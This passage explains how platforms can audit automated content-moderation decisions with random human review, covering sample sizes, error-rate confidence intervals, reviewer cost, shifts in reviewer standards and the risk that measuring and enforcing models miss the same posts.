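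Regular random audits check automated decisions without relying on the model. Suppose a platform has people review 400 randomly chosen automated removals in each language every month, and they find 20 mistakes in one language. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. If the next month's audit found 24 mistakes, the increase could easily be due to chance, but 40 would almost certainly mean the system had become worse.

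If two people judged each post and each took 18 seconds, the average in the Snapchat study, the work would take four hours in total. Reading threads would take longer, but a large platform could afford even several times as much work. Keeping people who know each language well enough to judge the posts may be harder.

Audits of posts that the software left up need larger samples. If auditors check 300 such posts and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For rare but serious harms such as credible threats, a platform also needs targeted searches and a quick way for victims to reach a person.

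An audit can also mislead if the auditors change their standards. Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views because the company had changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. Mixing some old posts into each audit would show whether the auditors had started to judge them differently.

Meta has begun to use AI to help measure how common violating content is, and plans to include the results in its next reports. If the model that measures violations misses the same kinds of posts as the model that enforces the rules, the results will leave those posts out. People reviewing a random sample without seeing the models' decisions could find them.
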